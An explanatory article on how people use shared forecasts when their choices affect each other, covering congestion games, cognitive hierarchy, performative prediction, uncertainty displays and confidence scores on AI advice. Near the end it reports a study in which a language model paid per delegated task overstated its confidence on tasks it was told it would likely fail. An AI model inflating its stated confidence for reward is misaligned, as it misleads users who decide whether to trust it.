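# How people use displayed forecasts when choosing against others, and whether showing uncertainty helps

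## Choosing when everyone sees the same forecast

A shared forecast is a prediction that many people see when their choices affect one another's results. Traffic apps supply such forecasts, as do the dashboards advertisers use to decide what to bid. For example, a taxi driver looking for a passenger might check the company's screen, which gives the chance of a pickup in each of three districts, and see that the North district is highest at 70%. The other drivers see the same screen. If enough of them head north, taxis there will outnumber passengers, and the actual chance of a pickup will be far below 70%.

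The statistics behind the 70% may have been sound. *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (Zhang, Hartline and Hullman, 2024) studies this problem with an experiment in which the company bases its forecast on where drivers went before any of them had a display to consult. The forecast describes those conditions well, but drivers change them by acting on it. Jessica Hullman explains in *What's a good supply demand model to study visualization equilibria*, a blog post from the same project, that a public display can still be useful because it can pool the experience of many drivers, each of whom has only limited experience of where the fares are.

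Researchers disagree about what such a screen should show. Some would show how uncertain the forecast is, others a single number, and others a record of how earlier forecasts turned out. They also disagree about how to judge the screen, because one that helps each driver choose well may leave the drivers as a group with fewer passengers.

### A game with two locations

The smallest version of the driver's problem has two locations, A and B, and a crowd so large that one person more or less makes no difference. Kayongo, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualization Equilibrium*, gave it to online participants as a choice between places such as beaches. Call p the share of people who choose A. In points, the payoffs are:

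A pays 40 − 30p

B pays 20 + 60p

The second line is easier to read as 80 − 60(1 − p), because 1 − p is the share at B. Someone alone would earn 80 at B or 40 at A, but earnings fall twice as fast at B as its share grows. This is a congestion game because earnings at each location fall as more people choose it.

A person's best response is the choice that pays most, given what the others do or what the person believes they will do. If a tenth of the crowd goes to A, A pays 37 and B pays 26, so the best response is A. If half the crowd goes to A, A pays 25 and B pays 50, so the best response is B. The switch comes where the two payoffs meet:

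40 − 30p = 20 + 60p, so 90p = 20 and p = 2/9.

When two-ninths of the crowd (about 22%) go to A, everyone earns 33.3 points and no one gains by moving alone. This is called a Nash equilibrium. The crowd could reach this split if the same two-ninths went to A every time, or if everyone picked A at random with probability 2/9.

Welfare here means the average payoff across the whole crowd. Weighting each location's payoff by the share of people who earn it gives

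W = p(40 − 30p) + (1 − p)(20 + 60p) = 20 + 80p − 90p².

The slope of this curve, 80 − 180p, is zero at p = 4/9, so the crowd does best with twice as many people at A as at equilibrium.

| Share at A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2/9 (equilibrium) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 4/9 (welfare optimum) | 26.7 | 46.7 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 10 |

The extra 4.4 points come from reduced crowding at B. If a few people move from B to A at the equilibrium, they lose almost nothing themselves. Payoffs fall for the two-ninths already at A, at a rate of 30 points per unit of share, and rise for the seven-ninths still at B, at a rate of 60. The total gain is much larger than the total loss, but it goes to the people who stay at B. At the optimum, a person at A earns 26.7 points and could earn 46.7 by switching, so the optimum will not last if everyone acts in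 their own interest.

If the screen now shows a forecast of 10% at A and everyone believes it, they all go to A and get 10 points instead of the 37 the forecast implied. If it shows 50%, they all go to B and get 20 instead of 50. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts self-negating. In their road traffic example, a service predicts light traffic on a route, so drivers switch to it and fill it up.

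Real groups coordinate better than that, at least when no forecast is displayed. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) discuss experiments with a game similar to the two-location game, in which players decide whether to enter a market. Entrants earn 1 if the market has room for all of them and nothing if too many enter, while players who stay out earn a certain 0.5. More players enter when the market is larger, even though they cannot communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who ran pilot experiments of this kind, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Still, too many players enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

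### When the crowd wants to stay together

In a coordination game, a choice pays more the closer it is to what others choose. Camerer and colleagues use a standard case, the stag hunt, in which each player picks H or L. H pays 1 if everyone picks it and nothing if even one player picks L. L pays a guaranteed amount x, between 0 and 1. There are two equilibria, everyone picking H and everyone picking L, and the second is worse for all players. A shared forecast can help lead players to either one. Players do best to pick H if they believe everyone else will, and L if they believe someone else will pick L, so either forecast comes true if they all believe it.

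Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits" from "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. Trackers do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecaster facing a group with a significant share of hermits can publish a correct forecast if a correct private one was possible. If the group is made up of trackers who fully believe the forecaster, a published forecast can come true even when no correct private one was possible. For example, a sound bank can fail because its depositors believed a forecast of its failure. This matters for judging displays, because a perfect track record in a coordination game may be due more to people following the forecasts than to the forecaster's knowledge.

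Taxi districts, roads and crowded beaches are congestion problems, and there an audience that believes the forecast is the forecaster's difficulty.

### How many steps ahead people think

Whether our driver should follow the screen depends on how the other drivers respond to it, and they face the same problem. Nash equilibrium avoids this endless guessing by assuming that every player's beliefs about the others are correct. A game called the beauty contest shows how far this assumption can be from how people play. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero, the only equilibrium. In experiments, the average is typically between 20 and 35.

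Behavioural economists describe this by levels of reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others and, in the simplest version, picks at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players. A level-2 player responds to a mix of levels 0 and 1. The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues puts numbers on the mix. The share of players who think exactly k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

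f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The model's one parameter, τ (tau), is the average number of reasoning steps players take. The distribution of players across levels follows from the assumption that each further step strains working memory more, so the ratio of level-k players to players one level below falls in proportion to 1/k. With τ = 1.5, the model has 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up.

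Each player in the model also makes a particular mistake. A level-k player knows the relative numbers of all the shallower thinkers but does not imagine that anyone else thinks k steps or more. So the player's belief about the share at a lower level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k − 1). For level 2 at τ = 1.5, that works out at 40% level 0 and 60% level 1, which is the mix that Zhang and colleagues described to the level-2 participants in the main version of their taxi experiment. (An alternative, the level-k model, has each player respond only to the level directly below.)

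The two-location game shows how these beliefs affect a shared forecast. If the screen shows an even split between A and B, it accurately forecasts the choices of level-0 players, who ignore the screen and choose at random.

- Level 1 expects half the crowd at A, compares 25 points with 50, and goes to B.
- Level 2 expects half of the level-0 players and none of the level-1 players at A. That makes 20%, just under the switching point of 22%, so level 2 goes to A.
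- Level 3 expects 45% at A, because it counts on the level-2 players being there, and goes to B. All higher levels do the same.

In total, 36% of the crowd chose A. The screen showed a forecast of 50%, which was 14 percentage points too high, although it was exactly right for the people who ignored it. The error would have been larger without the level-2 players, who depart from what the forecast seems to recommend.

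The answer is sensitive to τ, which is less certain than the frequent use of 1.5 suggests. Camerer and colleagues estimated it separately for 60 games and found a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. In beauty contests, they got 3.7 for game theorists, but values near zero in variants where the winning number was the average multiplied by a number above one, because players rarely saw that they should name very high numbers. For the market entry game, the one most like a congestion game, their estimate was only 0.73. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Behavioral Game Theory Models For Predicting Human Behavior* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2012) pooled nine sets of experiments, all with two-player games, and put τ between 0.51 and 0.59 with 99% confidence. It also found that a rival model predicted new data better. In that model, people think only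 a few steps and make mistakes more often when the mistakes reduce their payoff only slightly.

These differences are substantial in the two-location game. The share at A is 24% at τ = 0.73 and 29% at τ = 0.55, because level-2 players then think most of the crowd is level-0, expect A to be too full, and join the others at B. A mean of 1.5 is reasonable for an experiment, but it is an unreliable basis for telling a taxi company how far off its forecast will be.

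The same model accounts for the experimental finding that larger groups settle on the worse outcome more often in coordination games. In a two-player stag hunt, a level-1 player assumes the other player has a 50% chance of picking H (hunting the stag), so they pick H too if the safe option's payoff, x, is below 0.5. With three players, the chance that both of the others pick H is 25%, so a level-1 player picks H only if x is below 0.25. When x is between 0.25 and 0.5, the model therefore predicts that pairs will mostly hunt the stag and groups of three mostly won't.

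### What the screen can look like

A point display gives one number per option without showing how uncertain it is. In the two-location game, it could be two still bars showing that 10 of 30 earlier players went to A and 20 to B. Most public forecasts take this form. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a commuter who reads that her bus is five minutes away, goes to buy a coffee and misses it. Five minutes was the most likely time, but the bus could have come in anywhere from one to nine minutes.

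An uncertainty display shows the range or distribution of possible outcomes. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, proposed animating it. To make a hypothetical outcome plot, or HOP, the designer draws a sample of possible outcomes from the forecast distribution and shows each one as a frame. The two bars then change from frame to frame, showing 8 and 22 people, then 13 and 17, then 10 and 20. If the underlying rate is one in three, A will have six people or fewer, and so be the better choice, in about one frame in twelve. A viewer can learn this by counting frames, but not by looking at two still bars. Hullman and colleagues note that viewers get an imprecise picture because they see only a limited number of frames, and that they have to combine those frames in their heads.

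Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot so that people could take in a bus forecast at a glance on a phone. It splits the forecast distribution into equally likely pieces and draws one dot for each above a time axis, so the dots stack highest at the times the bus is most likely to arrive. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. An online demonstration, *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, explains that someone willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 can count two dots from the left and get to the stop by the time the second dot marks.

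A fan chart suits forecasts that run over time. It shows a central line with shaded bands that usually widen further ahead. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts made the format familiar. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, praised the fan chart for showing the range of plausible outcomes and whether the risks lay more on one side. Others had found it vague. Aikman and Barwell (2026), who collected reactions to Ben Bernanke's outside review of the Bank's forecasting, write that the review recommended retiring the chart and that the Bank's April 2026 report contained three scenarios and no central forecast.

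Hullman and colleagues and Kay and colleagues tested their designs on people who judged probabilities on their own. A bus's arrival time doesn't depend on whether passengers have looked at a dotplot, but the other drivers change their plans when they see the display, and no choice of format removes this difficulty. If the company bases the display on data from before drivers had it, the jumping bars or stacked dots show how much drivers' behaviour varied then. They leave out the uncertainty about how everybody will react to the display, which may matter most to the driver.

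Whether drivers learn about those reactions afterwards depends on what the company tells them. With choice-only feedback (also called bandit feedback), they learn only how their own choice turned out. A driver who went north and found no passenger can't tell whether they were unlucky or whether half the city's drivers had followed the same forecast. Full feedback also shows how many drivers went to each district, how far that was from the forecast, and what chance of a pickup the other districts would have offered. In the taxi experiment, Zhang and colleagues also showed each driver's own guess about the other drivers next to the result.

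### Forecasts that come true after people see them

The gap between the displayed forecast and the outcome after people have reacted to it is the forecast shift. In machine learning it counts as a case of distribution shift, the general name for data that stop resembling the data on which somebody built a model. A company that dislikes the gap can look for a forecast that already allows for the reaction. Kayongo and colleagues call such a forecast a visualization equilibrium, and define it as a fixed point. Write V(x) for the picture that displays a forecast x, and σ(V(x)) for the share of people who choose A after seeing that picture. The forecast x is a visualization equilibrium if

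x = σ(V(x)).

The definition includes how the forecast is displayed because people may react differently to the same number shown as still bars or as an animation. Each format can therefore have its own equilibrium.

Suppose, in an invented example, that when the screen shows a share x at A, the share who then go there is 0.6 − 0.5x. If the company displays the Nash equilibrium of 22%, then 49% go to A, and the forecast shift is 27 percentage points. If it displays 40%, exactly 40% go to A. The forecast is now correct, but people at A earn 28 points while people at B earn 44, so many of them are not giving their best response. A designer who wants either correct forecasts or Nash play should therefore not expect to get both. In this case, the crowd's errors raise its average payoff to 37.6 points, compared with 33.3 at the Nash equilibrium.

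In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that publishing an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and make the forecast wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) used a model of market prices to argue that a published forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Herbert Simon argued the same that year for election polls, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. Their argument lets R(x) be the outcome when a forecaster publishes x, with both numbers between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at x = 1 it cannot be above it. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the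 right edge, which must touch the diagonal.

This proves that a correct public forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that a forecaster may never learn this. The proof also assumes continuity, which can fail. If everyone in the two-location game took the screen at face value, the share at A would jump from everybody to nobody as the displayed figure passed 22%. A crowd with different levels of reasoning and a fair amount of guesswork may respond more smoothly, which would make the assumption more reasonable. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

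Machine learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences what it predicts. Their usual remedy for a forecast that has drifted is to retrain the model on fresh data, which works for the invented crowd. If the display shows 22%, 49% turn up. If it shows 49% the next time, 36% turn up, and repeating the process gives 42%, then 39%, approaching 40%. The error halves each time because turnout changes by half a point for every point of change in the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner set out the general theorem, which in this simple case (with squared error as the measure of accuracy) guarantees that retraining works if turnout changes by less than one point for each point of change in the forecast. If turnout changed by more than one point, each forecast would be further from the truth than the last.

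When retraining settles down, it produces what these researchers call a performatively stable model, meaning that no other model better fits the data that appear once it is in use. A performatively optimal model has the smallest error after people have reacted to it. The two can differ because a forecaster can also reduce error by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering can serve other goals too. A company that knew the invented crowd's habits could display 31% to get 44% at A, the welfare optimum. Each person would gain 0.2 points compared with the honest forecast of 40%, but the display would be wrong by 13 percentage points every time.

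Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the need for continuity by letting the forecaster randomise. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who can publish predictions and observe the results can always find predictions that are correct on average, and also under much stricter tests, however people react, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed bounds. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. But Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be nearly useless, matching outcomes on average while explaining none of their variation. This can happen in the two-location game with a fully trusting crowd. Suppose the screen shows 22% at A on 23 randomly chosen days out of 100, and 23% on the rest. When it shows 22%, A looks slightly better and everybody goes there. When it shows 23%, everybody goes to B. Over many days the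 average forecast and the average outcome are both about 23%, but the crowd earns less than 18 points a head, little more than half of what it would earn at the Nash equilibrium.

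## The case for showing how uncertain a forecast is

A forecast that is right on average can still lead people to a poor choice, even when their reactions don't affect the outcome. One main argument for showing uncertainty is that the best choice often depends on how far the outcome may fall from the middle of the forecast, which a single number doesn't show. The other is that people who see only a single number tend to take it as more certain than it is. Nearly all the experiments behind these arguments studied people whose results did not depend on what anyone else did.

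Suppose a bus will come in 8, 10 or 12 minutes, each equally likely. A passenger loses 1 point for every minute of waiting and 15 points for missing the bus. A display that gives a single time would show 10 minutes, the average and the middle of the three times.

| Passenger arrives | Cost if bus comes at 8 | Cost if bus comes at 10 | Cost if bus comes at 12 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
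| Minute 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Minute 10 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 5.67 |
| Minute 12 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

A passenger who treats the forecast of 10 as certain arrives at minute 10 expecting to lose no points, but loses 5.67 on average because the bus has already gone one time in three. A passenger who arrives at minute 8 loses only 2.

Now suppose the bus comes at minute 10 nine times out of ten, and at minutes 8 and 12 one time in twenty each. Someone who arrives at minute 10 would lose 0.85 points on average, while someone who arrives at minute 8 would still lose 2. The best choice is therefore different from before, even though the display would still show a point forecast of 10.

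The best time to arrive depends on the passenger, so advising everyone to arrive by minute 8 wouldn't suit them all. Someone with another bus close behind might lose only 3 points by missing the first. With the original odds, that passenger would lose 1.67 points on average by arriving at minute 10, less than by arriving at minute 8. (The two are equal when missing the bus loses 4 points.) A company that doesn't know its passengers' plans can't tell which time is best for each of them, but if it displays all three times, passengers can work out for themselves when to arrive.

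### How people read a single number

Showing only a point forecast would do less harm if people allowed for the missing uncertainty themselves. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They showed inflation forecasts for invented economies to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. When asked how much uncertainty a point forecast showed, half of the public participants correctly answered that they couldn't tell, while the other half saw little uncertainty. Experts were far more likely to notice that the information was missing.

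The researchers also asked how likely inflation was to land in a certain range. When shown the point forecast, more than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability, although they couldn't work one out from the chart. With a fan chart, about half picked the right probability band, and 79% could still read off the most likely value, compared with 80% for the point forecast. People found the fan chart harder to understand, rating it 4.1 for ease on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 for the point forecast.

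McMahon and colleagues conclude that the fan chart was the best format overall, partly because it was popular. A "speedometer", a dial with coloured bands for different ranges of inflation, scored slightly higher on accuracy when the researchers gave equal weight to the central forecast and the uncertainty around it, but both groups liked this format least.

McMahon and colleagues' results for dot plots may not apply to the quantile dotplots that Kay and colleagues designed for bus forecasts, in which each dot stands for an equally likely outcome. McMahon and colleagues tested a version, similar to one the US Federal Reserve publishes, in which each dot is one forecaster's best guess. Those dots show how much forecasters disagree, but many people took them to mean that there was little uncertainty about inflation itself.

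### Catching the bus

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing uncertainty leads to better choices. Their 408 online participants used a mock-up of a real bus app to decide when to go to the stop, making as many as 40 decisions each for money. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute watching television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends. They lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come and what they had earned.

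The researchers assigned each person to one of ten displays. The control group saw only the most likely arrival time. Three groups read a sentence giving a time and the chance (60%, 85% or 99%) that the bus would come then or later. The others saw charts, including intervals, a curve of the probability distribution, quantile dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, and a cumulative plot. The cumulative plot showed the chance of still catching the bus for each time a rider might reach the stop.

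Fernandes and colleagues scored each chosen time by what it would earn on average, over all the times the bus might come, divided by the average for the best possible choice. They did not use actual earnings because a passenger can make a bad choice and get lucky. By the last decision, people with the 50-dot plot reached 97% of the optimum (95% interval 95% to 98%), which was 5 percentage points better than the control group (interval 2 to 8 points). People with the cumulative plot did nearly as well, although earlier research had suggested that the public finds such plots difficult.

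The control group already scored about 92% of the optimum, and the average gain was modest. The larger benefit was fewer bad decisions. Scores with the 50-dot plot had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for the control group. The researchers' statistical model predicts that more than 95% of final decisions with the 50-dot plot would earn at least 80% of the optimum. With the point display, some could still fall below 70%.

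The sentences with 60% and 99% did nearly as well as the 20-dot plot, but the one with 85% did little better than showing no uncertainty. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may have treated 85% as almost certain. They also point out that a single probability suits only some stakes, so they don't expect 60% or 99% to work well everywhere. The bus company has the same problem when it advises everybody to arrive by minute 8.

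The benefits also took practice. Decisions with the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment, so a passenger seeing a dotplot for the first time would probably gain less. The control group hardly improved despite receiving the same feedback about when buses came, which suggests that feedback did little to help people who couldn't see how the odds differed between buses.

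A display can show uncertainty and still give a single number. Half of the designs printed the most likely arrival time beside the uncertainty display and half left it out. The two versions performed similarly in pilot tests, so the researchers combined them.

### After a forecast misses

Uncertainty displays may also help a forecaster keep people's confidence. Inflation of 4% looks like a failure if the forecast was 2%, but less so if the chart had 4% inside its shaded area. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues tested this with about 800 people, who each went through the experiment twice. (The paper's abstract gives 1,600 participants, but this is the number of runs.)

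In each run, participants first saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's new forecast, either as a point forecast or as a fan chart. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the forecast by an amount and in a direction that the researchers had assigned at random. Finally, they saw an updated forecast in the same format. They could revise their predictions after each of the last three steps, and they earned more for accurate ones.

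Before people saw the bank's forecast, 65% of their predictions for the last of the three years were within half a percentage point of it. The share rose to 90% after they saw the forecast, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to 84% after they saw the updated forecast.

The table shows how much further from the bank's forecast people were with a fan chart than with a point forecast, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A negative number means people with the fan chart stayed closer. An "unlucky" miss is one that moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the final year.

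| Stage | Both runs | First run only |
|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | +3 | +5 |
| After any miss | −1 (not significant) | +2 (not significant) |
| After an unlucky miss | −5 | 0 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −12 | −6 (not significant) |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | −25 | −15 |

At first, the point forecast influenced people slightly more than the fan chart did, as earlier studies had also found. After the worst misses, people who had seen a fan chart stayed considerably closer to the bank's forecast. McMahon and colleagues call this an "insurance policy". They put the fan chart's benefit after large unlucky misses at about 26 basis points and its initial disadvantage at about 5, and argue that the insurance is probably worth having even if such misses are rare.

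The table supports this less strongly than the comparison suggests. The 25-point effect applies only to large upward misses. It is 15 points in the first run, when nobody had yet seen the other format, and between 15 and 16 in an analysis of both runs that doesn't adjust for each person's own habits, so 15 is the safer estimate. Across all misses, the fan chart made no clear difference. The case for it therefore depends on caring more about the worst misses than about typical ones, which a central bank may have good reason to do because the worst misses are the most likely to damage its reputation. In the experiment, the formats also no longer differed significantly once people had seen the updated forecast.

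Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident, though most of the overconfidence remained. The researchers asked for a range that would "almost certainly include the true value", yet between 65% and 75% of the ranges were narrower than the one that held the middle half of past inflation figures. People may have chosen some of these narrow ranges as a gamble, because narrower ranges earned more if they were right. Fan charts widened people's ranges by about 0.07 percentage points on average, and charts whose shading covered 90% of outcomes widened them by about 0.12.

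Trust in a forecast also depends on how the forecaster presents uncertainty. In *In Dice We Trust*, Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024) had 498 Americans follow ten simulated presidential elections. The forecast picked the wrong winner in two of them. After each election, participants rated the forecast and chose which of four displays they wanted next time. They trusted quantile dotplots and short texts saying, for example, that a candidate wins in 85 out of 100 outcomes more than shaded intervals or an animation of balls falling through pegs. All four displays showed uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether a single number would have lost more trust.

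### Confidence scores on AI advice

Like the bus passenger, people who take advice from an AI system must decide how far to rely on a prediction that may be wrong, but the results for them are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the taxi experiment) in which people accepted advice more often when the system displayed high confidence. Their decisions were no better, because the cases where the system had low confidence were also hard for them. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful, but has no better way to find the right one, gains much less than a passenger who sees that a bus may come early and can leave home sooner.

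It also matters which part of an answer the uncertainty refers to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. A control group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading over the words with the highest uncertainty. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

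The shaded words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% in the control group. The increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. Both kinds of detail about what might be wrong seem to have reassured people.

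Poor uncertainty scores may have been part of the problem. Villavicencio and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They wanted a realistic test, so they did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores. They note that such scores are often too confident when the answer is wrong. Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, drew each bus's arrival from the same distribution that their displays showed.

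Other evidence is mixed. In a randomised trial reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Highlighting uncertain words made people follow wrong advice less often in at least some settings. But neither the highlighting nor the trial's two other interventions generally made people better at telling good advice from bad.

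Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) found in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* that even accurate probabilities can be difficult to use. Their 703 participants played a card game with no opponents. In each of 24 rounds, they saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI system's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. For most groups, the estimates were designed to be accurate, so that among piles rated at 70%, for example, about 70% of the drawn cards would be red.

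The researchers varied alignment, meaning how well the AI's estimate fitted people's own impressions. When alignment is good, if both the person and the AI are more confident of red in one case than in another, a red card is at least as likely in that case. To make alignment worse in one group, the researchers showed people too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's estimate, and too many red cards when it was less red. People whose first guess was the less likely colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the better one in the groups with better alignment. Part of this difference may be due to the cards people saw, which also differed between the groups.

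The researchers then adjusted the AI's estimates to fit better with the confidence that people in the badly aligned group reported. This raised the share of good final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. A taxi company would face the same difficulty with drivers who know a district well, because even if its published probabilities are accurate, it may not know how they fit with each driver's own estimate.

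People may also need time to learn what a display of uncertainty means. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) treat the display as one part of a repeated game between a system and its user in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. The system signals its uncertainty, the user accepts or checks the answer, and the consequences influence what the user does next time. If this works, users learn which signals to check and which to accept. In a pilot study with 180 people, this arrangement increased checking and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers. Because the design combined signals with consequences, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the display alone.

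Dotplots may have worked better for bus passengers than uncertainty scores did for medical questions partly because the passengers got more practice. They had up to 40 decisions in which to learn what the dots meant for their earnings, while Villavicencio and colleagues gave people only eight questions.

If people act on a signal, its sender also has a reason to distort it. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model earned a fee whenever a simulated user delegated a task to it. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where the researchers had told it that its chance of success was low. On real maths questions, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy rose from about 10 to 19 percentage points with this incentive. No human users took part, but a company that wants people to follow its forecasts could have a similar reason to make those forecasts look more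 certain than they are.

### Misreading the display

A fair criticism of uncertainty displays is that people misread them too. Yang and colleagues write that people tend to mentally push probabilities towards 0 or 1. On the last day of the 2016 US presidential campaign, a prominent forecast gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, and many people were shocked when Donald Trump won. Yang and colleagues asked about 50 people per display to make judgements from uncertain forecasts. From the results, they estimated that people shown dotplots treat a 71% chance as if it were about 87%.

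A designer can compensate by displaying more uncertainty than the forecast has. Yang and colleagues roughly doubled the spread in their dotplots and told participants so in a note, but this had little or no effect on trust. But they cite earlier research in which the same kind of correction substantially improved people's decisions.

Someone who reads 71% as 87% still knows that the other candidate might win, which is better than seeing only the favourite's name. Half of the members of the public in the Bank of England study saw little uncertainty in a point forecast. Misreading is therefore a stronger reason to test formats than to return to a single number. In the bus experiment, people using plain intervals, perhaps the most familiar way to show uncertainty, still made some very poor decisions after 40 attempts.

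### When others can see the forecast

For shared forecasts, a more serious objection is that none of these experiments was a game between people. In the Bank of England experiment, for example, participants' expectations didn't affect inflation, although they do in the laboratory economies described in the next section. Only a few experiments, covered in later sections, have shown HOPs or other uncertainty displays to players whose results depend on one another's choices.

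The payoffs of a game determine whether the spread of outcomes matters. In the two-location game, payoffs change at a steady rate as the crowd grows, so anyone who simply wants the highest average payoff needs only the average share expected at A. If the share is equally likely to be 12% or 32%, A pays 33.4 points on average and B pays 33.2, the same as if the share were certain to be 22%. An uncertainty display would help only someone who also cares about risk. That person might have another reason to prefer A, since its payoff varies by 6 points and B's by 12.

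The market entry game is closer to the bus example, because a player's payoff drops to zero as soon as the market is too full. Suppose a market has room for 10 players, and there is a 40% chance that 5 others will enter and a 60% chance that 10 will. A player who enters will find room only 40% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.4, while staying out pays a certain 0.5. A point forecast of 8 other entrants is correct on average, but it leads to the wrong choice because it makes entering look safe.

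But the protection that fan charts give a forecaster could do harm in a game. In the experiment by McMahon and colleagues, the central bank's forecasts were the best possible and missed only by chance, so people were right to stay close to the forecast after a miss. A taxi forecast can miss because too many drivers followed it, and it will miss in the same direction again if they all keep following it. If the shaded area is wide enough to include the miss, drivers may attribute the miss to chance when they should change their plans.

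## The case for showing a single clear number

A bus passenger has to predict a bus. A driver choosing a district has to predict other drivers who are looking at the same screen, and this may give a single number an advantage that it doesn't have for people deciding alone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each person's best choice depends on what the others do.
2. What the others do depends on what they take from the display.
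3. People take much the same thing from a single number, but different things from a distribution.
4. A single number therefore makes the others easier to predict, so everyone can choose better.

The first premise holds in any game, though more strongly in some than in others. The second is only partly true, because some people ignore the displayed forecast and others know their district well enough to overrule it.

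The third point is the most doubtful. In the survey by McMahon and colleagues, the public identified the most likely value about equally well in every format, so showing a distribution with its centre marked doesn't seem to make people's readings of the centre vary more. People also disagreed about how much uncertainty the single number showed.

A single number could still bring people together in another way. Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, consider a person who combines their own guess about inflation with the central bank's forecast, giving more weight to whichever seems more precise:

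prediction = (ψ × own guess + ω × bank's forecast) / (ψ + ω)

Here ψ is the precision of the person's own guess and ω is the precision they attribute to the bank. Suppose the bank forecasts 2% and two people's own guesses are 1% and 3%. If both think the bank is exactly as precise as they are, they will predict 1.5% and 2.5%. If they think it is three times as precise, they will predict 1.75% and 2.25%, which halves the gap between them. People who take a missing band to mean that there is little uncertainty will give the bank more weight and so agree more with one another. But a designer who leaves out the band for this reason is relying on people to overrate the forecast.

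### Economies that run on predictions

Economists test such displays in learning-to-forecast experiments, in which participants' predictions of inflation help to determine inflation. The version that Rholes and Petersen used with groups of seven repeats these steps:

1. Participants see past inflation, past interest rates and the current shock to demand.
2. They predict inflation for each of the next two periods and say how far off they expect to be.
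3. A computer takes the group's median prediction for each period and uses the two medians to calculate current inflation.
4. Participants see the result, and the next period begins.

The calculation in the third step is

inflation now = 1.54 × (median for next period) − 0.58 × (median for the period after) + 0.08 × (demand shock).

The first number is positive because people who expect higher prices tomorrow buy more today, which raises today's prices. The second is negative because people who expect prices to rise later want to keep money for tomorrow. If both medians rise by one percentage point, current inflation rises by 0.96 points, so a shared belief about inflation is nearly self-fulfilling.

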